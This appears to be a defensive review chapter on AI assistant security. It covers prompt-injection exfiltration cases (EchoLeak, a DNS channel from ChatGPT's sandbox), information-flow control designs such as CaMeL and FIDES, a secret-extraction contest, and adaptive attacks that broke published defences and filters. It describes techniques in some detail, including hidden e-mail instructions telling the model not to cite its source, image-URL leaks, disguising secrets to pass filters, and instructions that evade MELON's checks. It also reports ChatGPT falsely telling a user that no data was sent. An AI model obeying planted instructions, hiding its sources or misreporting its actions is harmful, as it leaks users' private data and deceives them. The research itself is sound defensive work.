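The guarantee weakens quickly when the same information appears in several records. If one record can change a probability by a factor of e^*ε*, then *k* records can change it by e^(*kε*), and the *δ* allowance grows too. With an *ε* of 2, two copies of Bruno's phone number give a factor of about 55, and seven copies give about 1.2 million. With seven copies, a one-in-a-million chance of extraction could become a near certainty without breaking the guarantee.

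Seven copies is a realistic number, since VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times and, according to the report, repeated sequences count as separate units. In a hospital, Bruno's diagnosis may appear in a referral, several test results, a discharge letter and every invoice. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing at 50 repetitions with an *ε* of 5, but the formula gives a factor of e²⁵⁰ for that case, which is too large to limit anything. Their result is therefore good evidence only about the attacks they tried.

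The hospital could make the patient the protected unit by grouping all of Bruno's records and limiting their combined effect. Keeping the same *ε* would then require more noise or many more patients. Someone also has to work out which records concern whom. If Anna's file mentions her brother Bruno's bipolar disorder, that sentence will count as Anna's data, and Bruno's guarantee will not cover it.

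Some secrets appear in so many records that no choice of unit protects them. Suppose 5,000 of the bank's e-mails, written by hundreds of employees, mention the planned merger. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many records have in common, including the merger. No single e-mail or employee has much influence on the model, so the training can satisfy differential privacy while the model still learns that the merger is coming.

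### Leaving the data out of training

Differential privacy limits how far a model trained with Bruno's record can differ from one trained without it. If the developer never trains on the record, there is no difference, so both *ε* and *δ* are zero for that record. The model loses only what it would have learned from the record.

This is a small loss for most confidential records. A model does not need to memorise Anna's appointments to answer her questions, because the portal can load them when she logs in. Training on hospital documents makes more sense when the hospital wants the model to learn a skill, such as writing discharge letters in its usual style. The hospital could then remove names and numbers from a set of letters and fine-tune on them with DP-SGD, in case the removal missed some.

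Finding every copy is the hard part. *Train Once, Answer All* removed 1,000 sequences from the training data of a small model and then tried to extract them. The model still reproduced a significant number, although it had never seen their exact text. Near copies may have remained in the data, or the sequences may have been predictable. Nobody can predict a random account number from other text, but near copies are a problem for a bank whose staff paste account numbers into e-mails, spreadsheets and support tickets. The developer also has to search before training, because once a model has learned from a record, the only way to get the same assurance is to train a new model without it.

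The hospital controls its own fine-tuning data but not what the developer collected from the web. Whether the developer may also train on the hospital's conversations depends on the contract. The hospital could adapt the random-number test for system prompts by putting a random number into some of its conversations and later trying to extract it from the developer's next model. Finding the number would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on those conversations. Failing to find it would be very weak evidence that the developer hadn't, since Makhlouf and colleagues recovered only 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared only once in the training data.

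## Assistants that send data out, and designs that prevent it

In all the cases discussed so far, the attacker could read the model's replies. An outsider who e-mails a prompt injection to a doctor's AI assistant usually cannot read its replies, and so needs another way to get the data out.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let such an outsider steal data: the assistant has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. An assistant can send data out even without an e-mail tool, for example by including an image in its reply whose address ends with a patient's name. To load the image, the browser requests that address, and whoever runs the image's web server can read the name in the request.

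Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft. If the assistant reads patient records and outside e-mail but has no way to send anything, a planted instruction can only mislead the doctor. Willison lists 17 flaws of this kind in products between April 2023 and June 2025, and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. Blocking a route does not make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, so the product can leak again if an attacker finds another route.

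### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but their mailboxes also contain e-mails from outsiders. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending a single e-mail. The flaw, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, did not require the victim to click on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's defences.

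The e-mail first had to reach the model's context. It had many sections that each claimed to cover a common office topic, such as parental leave or the arrival of new staff, and each section repeated the instructions so that an employee's ordinary question about one of these topics could retrieve them. Microsoft's prompt injection filter let the e-mail through because it was written as if for its human recipient and never mentioned AI.

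The instructions made the model put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its replies, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The employee's browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that fetched content from any address it received. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft's server, which passed the secret to the attacker. The e-mail also contained an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, which kept Copilot from naming it as a source.

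Anything in the context could leak in this way, including earlier messages and retrieved documents. Copilot's access control did not prevent this, because the employee was allowed to see all of it.

Microsoft finalised a patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that it had fully mitigated the flaw and customers did not need to act. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, reports no exploitation in the wild.

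None of these accounts identifies the step that Microsoft changed. It could have closed a route, and so broken the chain, by removing the alternative links or restricting the Teams service. It probably left the other two conditions in place, since Copilot is useful largely because it reads outside e-mail alongside internal files. Microsoft has since published an advisory for another information disclosure flaw, Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Such flaws can have many causes, so the advisory's title alone is not evidence that the same weakness returned.

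### Domain-name lookups from ChatGPT's sandbox

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a flaw that let data out by a less obvious route. ChatGPT can write and run Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, in an isolated environment called a sandbox. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections from the sandbox and restricted what the web-search tool could send. Before a custom version of ChatGPT (a GPT) could send data to an outside service, the user had to approve the destination and the content.

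Code in the sandbox could still look up domain names. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address, and other servers can relay a request for any longer name ending in example.com to a server that the domain's owner controls. Code in the sandbox could therefore put fragments of a conversation in front of an attacker's domain name and look up the resulting name. The attacker's server received the fragments in these requests and joined them together.

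The private data here was the user's messages and uploaded files. The untrusted text could be a prompt the user had copied from a website, perhaps one promising better answers or free premium features. It could also be the instructions of a custom GPT. Check Point built a "personal doctor" GPT and gave it a PDF with a patient's name and lab results. The GPT interpreted the results as expected, while the attacker's server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. No approval dialog appeared, and when the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. The attacker could also send commands back in replies to the lookups and so control the sandbox remotely.

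OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* reports that it is unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Check Point does not describe the fix, but the flaw was in what the sandbox could send, so OpenAI presumably fixed it there. That would block this route regardless of the prompt. A malicious GPT could still instruct the model to collect names and diagnoses, but it would need another way to send them.

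### Separating planning from reading

Both companies had blocked the obvious ways to send data out but overlooked another. Information-flow control instead uses software outside the model to label each piece of data by secrecy and trust, track the labels as the assistant works, and check them before a tool runs.

Designs that prevent an assistant from sending data out work best if the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using a privileged model that reads the user's request and has access to the tools, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the text only by a variable name, so it can pass the text along without reading it.

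CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of very little progress. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL addresses a weakness that remains with two models, where a planted instruction cannot change the plan but can still change the data the plan uses. Suppose a doctor asks a two-model assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's last e-mail. If an attacker can alter that e-mail, the assistant will follow the right plan but send the report to the wrong person.

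In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an e-mail, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores it with a record of its source and permitted uses. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these values against a policy. According to TechSpot, it can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

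*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. Its planning model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, rather than writing the whole program in advance. FIDES hides a result from the planning model, by storing it in a variable, only if the result's label is more restrictive than the labels of the text the model has already read. The model may therefore see an e-mail's date, which the mail system supplies, but not its body, which a stranger may have written.

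### An e-mail task, step by step

A FIDES label records whether data is trusted and can also list the people who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. Anything a model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output.

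Suppose Dr Weber asks her AI assistant to summarise her three latest e-mails and send the summary to Nurse Roth. Two are from other doctors, Lang and Okafor, about their patients. The third is from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to forward all three e-mails to an outside address.

1. The planner reads Weber's request, which FIDES treats as trusted, and calls the tool that fetches e-mails.
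2. The software labels the bodies untrusted and lists each e-mail's sender and recipient as its readers. It stores the bodies in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the variables. This model reads the hidden instruction and may follow it, but it has no tools, so it can only write a bad summary.
4. The software stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted. Its permitted readers are {Weber, Lang} ∩ {Weber, Okafor} ∩ {Weber, stranger} = {Weber}.
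5. The planner calls the e-mail tool, with Roth as the recipient and the variable as the text. The software checks this call against the policy before the tool runs.

Whether Roth gets the summary depends on the policy. A strict confidentiality policy permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents, so it would block this one. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of a looser policy for Teams messages, which permits any message that the planner chose in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user wants to share the contents. This policy permits the message because Weber asked for the summary to go to Roth and the planner has read nothing untrusted.

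If the planner opens the e-mails itself, its context becomes untrusted, and it may obey the stranger and try to send the e-mails to the outside address. The looser policy then checks the recipients. The outside address is not among the permitted readers, so the software asks Weber before sending anything, whether or not the model recognises the attack.

The same check can catch mistakes when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft, an assistant has read a colleague's preview of quarterly sales and is about to answer an e-mail from someone who isn't yet allowed to see the figures. Under the combined label, only the user may read the reply, so the assistant cannot send it without asking.

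Some tasks depend on what an e-mail contains. For example, Weber might ask the assistant to add an event to her calendar whenever an e-mail requests a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model check for a request and restrict its answer to "true" or "false", which gives the planner only one bit of untrusted information. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can accept it and let the planner continue. A stranger could still trick the quarantined model into answering "true", which might put a bogus meeting in Weber's calendar.

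### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible states of all the data that the tools can read or change. Write *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ if their public parts are identical, whatever secrets they contain. Suppose the assistant starts from *d*₁ and takes a certain series of steps, and let *g* be the effect of those steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every *d*₂ with *d*₁ =_L *d*₂,

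*g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂)

In words, if the same steps ran on different secrets, the public data would be the same. The public data includes everything an outsider can receive, such as a sent e-mail, so the steps cannot have copied a secret into any of it. This guarantee holds for every planted instruction, provided the labels and policies are correct.

The property does not cover what the assistant's choice of steps can reveal. Suppose Weber tells the assistant to order a diabetes leaflet for Bruno from an outside supplier if his blood test is positive. The order contains only his name, which came from her request, but the supplier can infer the result from whether an order arrives. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. The property also does not cover what timing and the size of network messages can reveal.

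A stronger property, *non-interference*, also requires the choice of steps to be independent of the secrets. The hospital portal with access control has this guarantee, since nothing in Anna's session depends on Bruno's record. Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too restrictive for an assistant that has to work with secrets. After opening a single patient's file, the assistant could hardly send anything out, even an order for printer paper.

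### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. They paired each task with every attack in its setting, and the planted instructions named the tools available to the assistant. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policies switched off and to zero with them on.

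The benchmark's scoring still recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, all in the Slack setting, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection. Across all the assistants they tested, the discounted cases included calls the policy had blocked but also actions it permitted, such as sending a harmless Slack message. The result of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker may still get something the policy allows.

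The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary assistant, no policy | Ordinary assistant with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary assistant under the same policy. A hospital that now runs an unprotected assistant would instead compare the first and last columns, where the average falls from 84% to 50%.

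Some of this loss comes from the model, GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. These mistakes are why FIDES did worse than the ordinary assistant on travel tasks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the loss is probably smaller today.

But a better model cannot recover all of the loss. In about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, the right action depended on what the assistant read. Many of the banking tasks required it to open a file and follow the instructions inside, which is what an attacker wants it to do. Restricting answers to "true" or "false" might have made some of these tasks possible, but the tests did not include this.

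*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a larger drop in task completion when it applied FIDES's policy within a different system. The assistant completed only 33.2% of the AgentDojo tasks under that policy, compared with 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. It completed 83.7% with AgentDojo's built-in defence, in which a model picks the tools the task needs before work begins. That defence offers no guarantee, and 20 attacks got past a defence of this kind in tests by Costa and colleagues.

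*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering and two prompt-based defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. The drop is larger for an assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it can see anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it predicted. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker could not add new steps, but a deceptive screen could steer the assistant into the wrong branch and, for example, send it to a malicious website.

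How much usefulness a system loses to these protections also depends on how an operator divides the work among several assistants. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different arrangements without running any language models, and found that more densely connected systems tended to lose less usefulness. An operator could use such an analysis to compare designs before building one, though real models may make mistakes that the analysis doesn't account for.

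### From research to products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers who build assistants. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES as experimental and gives the example of an assistant that handles bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker hides an instruction in a public bug report, telling the assistant to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The assistant may open the file, but the software then treats its context as private and blocks the comment because anyone could read it.

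GitHub has also added labels to the server through which assistants access its data. Its programming assistant, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that so far enforces policies for only some of that server's tools and none from other suppliers. The policy intervenes only when untrusted text, private data and a public destination are all involved, so it does not interrupt an assistant that works only with public projects or only with private ones.

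Developers have to supply correct labels. The Agent Framework treats data from a tool as trusted and public if nobody has labelled it. If a hospital connected its patient database and forgot the label, the policy would let the assistant post records anywhere. A stricter default would be safer, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept one. Data can also be labelled wrongly. GitHub's server labels everything in a private project as trusted, so an attacker who gets text into such a project can give the assistant instructions that the software won't recognise as untrusted.

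### Exits without a policy, and users who approve or attack

The policy must also cover every route by which data can leave. EchoLeak leaked its secret through an image in the assistant's reply to the user. FIDES as tested checks tool calls but not replies, so it would have allowed that leak unless the operator had added a check. Microsoft now suggests treating links in replies as public channels if they lead to unapproved sites. The ChatGPT flaw would have been harder to anticipate, because a policy that treated the sandbox as having no outside connection would have let code there handle confidential data.

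Labels would not have identified the malicious prompt in the ChatGPT case either, because FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, including a prompt copied from a stranger's website. A confidentiality policy could still have protected an uploaded medical file, but only if the operator had labelled the file private and known that the sandbox could send data out.

When a policy would block an action, the operator can have the software ask the user to approve it. This makes the assistant more useful, but the guarantee now depends on the user's judgement. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue. If Weber has approved fifty harmless messages that day, she may approve the fifty-first without reading the recipient's address. Microsoft's prototype for Copilot CLI shows the user why a call has failed the policy, which should help, though users can still approve the call without reading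 the explanation. For the most sensitive records, the hospital could block such calls outright and accept that the assistant will sometimes fail at legitimate tasks.

The guarantee does not cover hostile users, because FIDES assumes that users are trustworthy. The operator could add a check that the user may read everything that contributed to a reply. This would stop Anna from receiving an answer based on Bruno's record, as access control already does, but it would also block answers that users need. For example, a hospital receptionist may be allowed to know how long a patient's appointment should be, but not the diagnosis that determines its length. The appointment length carries the same label as the diagnosis, so the software would block both.

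The operator could make an exception for the appointment's length and restrict the answer to 15, 30 or 60 minutes. Each answer would then reveal at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. But two answers have nine possible combinations, so a receptionist who could choose the questions might need only two answers to identify one of eight diagnoses.

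## Twelve published defences tested by adaptive attackers

An operator that can't keep a secret out of the context, or can't give up the tasks that information-flow control would prevent, has to rely on instructions, training and filters. Published defences of this kind do far worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to target a particular defence, than in their original tests. Papers that introduce these defences often report that almost no attack got through, but the attacks they test are usually older than the defence, whereas a real attacker can study the defence first.

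### A contest over a six-character secret

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest they ran at SaTML, an academic conference on machine-learning security. The secret was a random string of six letters and digits, placed in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. Each defending team could add up to 512 characters of instructions, a short program that edited the replies, and a prompt for a second language model that also edited them. Attacking teams first practised on each defence with random secrets, then had ten guesses at one fixed secret. There are about 57 billion possible strings, so a correct guess almost certainly meant that the model had leaked the secret.

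The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences after checking that the model remained useful, and attackers broke all 44. Only 4% of the 137,063 chats led to a correct guess, but most teams tried each defence many times. At least one chat succeeded in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence (51%).

The best defences used decoys, which are false secrets placed in the prompt next to the real one. Attackers noticed that the same string kept coming back, told the model to ignore it, and repeated this until the real secret appeared. Many defences also used a filter to delete the secret from replies, but the attackers got the model to describe it character by character in a form the filter did not recognise.

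Some filters revealed information about the secret. One kind replaced certain characters of the secret wherever they appeared, so attackers could work out those characters from the answers to harmless questions. Other defences changed their response only when a reply contained the true secret, so attackers could check a candidate without using up a guess, much as Qwen3 32B's refusals helped users guess a diagnosis.

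GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better than Llama 2, but six of the seven best defences used Llama 2. Team Hestia, which won prizes for both its defence and its attack, explains that GPT-3.5 was harder to jailbreak but, once jailbroken, could follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret. Llama 2 was easier to jailbreak but usually stated the secret in a form close to the original, which a filter could catch.

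Both models are old, and 512 characters leave little room for instructions or code, so a current product would probably do better. But the defenders knew exactly which six characters they had to protect, whereas a hospital's filter would have to detect any fact about any patient, in any wording.

### Twelve defences in four families

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with much stronger attacks. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and some smaller organisations, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

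Three defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. RPO adds protective text that has been automatically optimised against known jailbreaks.

Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will also resist new ones.

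Four of the twelve defences are guardrail filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models that their developers trained to tell harmless prompts from known attacks. Google has not published how Model Armor works.

The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model the untrusted text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it, so the software rejects the text. MELON runs the assistant a second time but replaces the user's request with a harmless one, such as summarizing a text. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from a planted instruction.

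### Automated and human attackers

Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks score each attempt and build on the best ones, like the adaptive attack that He and colleagues used on medical dialogues. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per test case. The reinforcement-learning attack also updates the weights of the model that writes the attacks, so that it gets better at beating the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues used a third method only against RPO. It calculates promising changes from the defended model's own weights, and they consider methods of this kind still unreliable for language models.

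The study also included a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote planted instructions for simulated assistants and could watch each assistant's tool calls as it worked.

Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. The search attack raised that rate to 96%.

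The table gives results for the other seven defences, also on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. All figures are percentages of cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
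| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

PIGuard did best with Gemini, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Gemini completed almost as many tasks with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching as it did without a defence, but they gave it little protection.

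People did better than the automated search attack. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. People had an advantage because up to 500 of them worked on a scenario that the search attack attempted only once. But the best individual who tried all 29 also did better than the search attack, succeeding in 75%. In a few challenges, the share of submissions that succeeded rounds to 0.0%, but Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge.

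They left out designs such as CaMeL, where planted text cannot affect the plan, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks, which is consistent with the losses Costa and colleagues measured.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

The problem is clearest in the GPT-5 Mini columns, where the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence. A developer who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed attack could truthfully report that no attack had succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 81% with Protect AI.

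A fixed set consists of attacks that worked on some earlier model. Developers can train on those attacks or similar ones, and a low success rate afterwards may show only that the model recognises them. In most machine-learning tasks, a system that overfits the test examples is still useful on similar inputs, but an attacker will look for inputs that are different.

The search attack defeated MELON more often when the attacking program had a description of the defence. Without one, it succeeded in 76% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find planted instructions that worked only during the real run. When Nasr and colleagues supplied a description, the program soon learned to write instructions that told the assistant to ignore them if it was only summarising. The second run then showed no sign of the attack, and the success rate rose to 95%. Security engineers normally assume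 that attackers know how a defence works, because descriptions leak, and MELON's developers had published one.

Measured success rates also depend on how many attempts the attackers make. When the search attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, it needed a median of 58 queries. A test limited to 15 attempts, like the one behind the published Gray Swan figures for Opus 5, would have missed at least half of these successes. The two tests used different attacks, so this does not show that Opus 5 would fail similarly, and newer models may well resist the 2025 attacks better. But a supplier's reported attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the supplier also reports how many attempts the attackers made and whether they could adapt.

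Even a strong adaptive test cannot prove that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A hospital can reasonably trust a defence more after skilled people have spent months failing to break it, but their failure does not show that the defence holds for every permitted input.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

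Several papers try to explain mathematically why attackers keep succeeding. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a trained model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the two parts give to a text, the whole model gives it the probability

P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊

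The weight *α* is small after training, so the model rarely behaves badly when nobody is attacking it. But a prompt changes the weights. When the model reads text that the badly behaved part would be much more likely to write, it gives that part more influence over what comes next. Suppose each sentence of the prompt is, on average, about e^*β* times as likely under the bad part as under the good one. In a simplified version of the argument, the odds in favour of the bad part after *n* sentences are

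odds = (*α* / (1 − *α*)) × e^(*βn*)

If *α* is one in a million and *β* is 1, the odds reach 99 to 1 after 19 sentences. If further training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer in ordinary use, the attacker needs 26 sentences, only seven more.

Wolf and colleagues prove that a long enough prompt exists for any *α* above zero. Under further assumptions, they show that a protective system prompt only makes the attack longer, and that a user can split the attack across several messages if each has a length limit. Generating several replies and choosing the best-behaved one does not guarantee safety either.

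The theorem assumes that the mixture describes the model well. It also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however much text the model has read. Wolf and colleagues found some support for this in tests on Meta's LLaMA models, but nobody has shown that it holds for current commercial ones. The size of *β* also matters. If it were 0.01 in the example, the attacker would need about 1,800 sentences, which an operator could prevent by limiting conversation length. The theorem does not apply if training removes the bad behaviour completely, but nobody knows how to check whether it has.

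### Filters that are weaker than the model

If training cannot remove a behaviour, a separate filter might still block the prompts that cause it. Operators want this filter to be small and fast because it has to read every message. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

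The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are locked messages that the sender can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. The steps of that computation must be done in order, so using more computers at once does not help. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles since 1996, and most believe they are secure, but nobody has proved it.

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits.
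2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally makes random choices between possible words. The attacker runs it with the puzzle's digits in place of the random ones.
3. The filter sees a prompt that looks as ordinary as any other. It does not have time to open the puzzle, so it cannot tell that the prompt contains one.
4. The model works out the digits from the choice of words, opens the puzzle and carries out the request.

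There must be many possible innocent prompts for this to work, because a choice among only a few could not carry a hidden message.

Ball and colleagues prove only that a model with this weakness exists, by constructing one that opens puzzles in this way. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot does not look for hidden digits in a request for a soup recipe. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical.

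The paper also covers models that cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Even a filter with far more computing time can fail in this case. That would matter to a hospital that suspected its supplier of building in a back door.

Ball and colleagues show that checking the model's output can also fail, even if the filter has more time than the model, although the task seems easier because the filter can read both the prompt and the reply. *Harmful* here means whatever an imaginary perfect judge would call harmful, and the filter cannot consult that judge. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this judge sees only the reply, whereas the filter also sees the prompt. The filter therefore fails because harm can be hard to recognise, and the result does not apply where harm is easy to recognise.

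Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the argument as showing that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". This goes further than the theorems, which show that no fast filter works for every possible model. A particular product might have no hole, or none that anyone could find, but its supplier could not establish this from the filter alone.

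In the more recent *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) make a broader claim with weaker support. They argue that some harmful replies will always get through if training makes them less likely but never impossible, and if the filter can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt. This cannot hold for every such filter, because one that always returned the same refusal would let nothing harmful through. The claim makes sense only if the filter has to return one of the model's own replies.

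In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, a filter sampled several replies and passed on the one that looked least risky. With Llama 3.2 3B, the share of harmful replies fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. With the larger Nemotron-3-Super 120B, it fell from 24% to 12% and 9% at the same query counts. The researchers describe this as a plateau above zero, but the fall from 12% to 9% could equally be part of a slow decline. They also used keywords and similar signals to decide which replies were harmful, so a filter that applied the same rule and refused whenever it found a violation would have scored zero. They do not claim that safe models are impossible, and their results are best read as a measurement of a few simple filters.

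### What an attack costs

A theorem that a successful prompt exists does not establish how long it takes to find one. The experiment by Nasr and colleagues does not settle this either, because they deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all.

Their query counts still give some idea of how much effort an attack takes. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries when it succeeded. None of the seven defences in the table raised this above 46. For GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58 without a defence and reached its highest value, 110, with MELON. These medians leave out the cases in which the attack failed after 800 queries, so they understate the average number of queries. But the difference between 13 queries and 46 matters little to an attacker who can run a script, though it matters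 more if the operator suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages.

Layering defences can make a successful attack harder still. If two filters each missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But real filters often miss the same attacks because their developers train them on similar examples. An adaptive attacker also looks for attacks that get past every layer. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

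Layered defences have still made a difference in practice. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) showed that several commercial chat products have the weakness of light input filters, while ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the same attack. The resistant products often began to produce forbidden text and then removed it, which suggests that they also checked their output. Removing text after it appears works less well for secrets, because a customer's PIN has leaked once the user sees it.

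*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), notes that some defences run the model several times for each query, which makes every answer slower and more expensive, even for honest users. The more advanced attacks are also expensive, but an attacker needs to find only one that works. The survey lists fewer defences than attacks and describes defensive research as lagging far behind.

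A security guarantee can be very strong even if it rests only on how long an attack would take. Encryption relies on this, because anyone could decrypt a message by trying every key, but with a good cipher that would take too long. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break within a day. Developers can harden filters through long red teaming, but nobody has shown that breaking a filter is anywhere near as hard as breaking a cipher.

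### From harmful content to confidential data

Of these results, only those from the SaTML contest directly measure how well a defence keeps a secret. The tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers, the theorems on filters and the experiments by Dutt and colleagues concern harmful content, such as instructions for making weapons. Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers any behaviour that one can score from good to bad.

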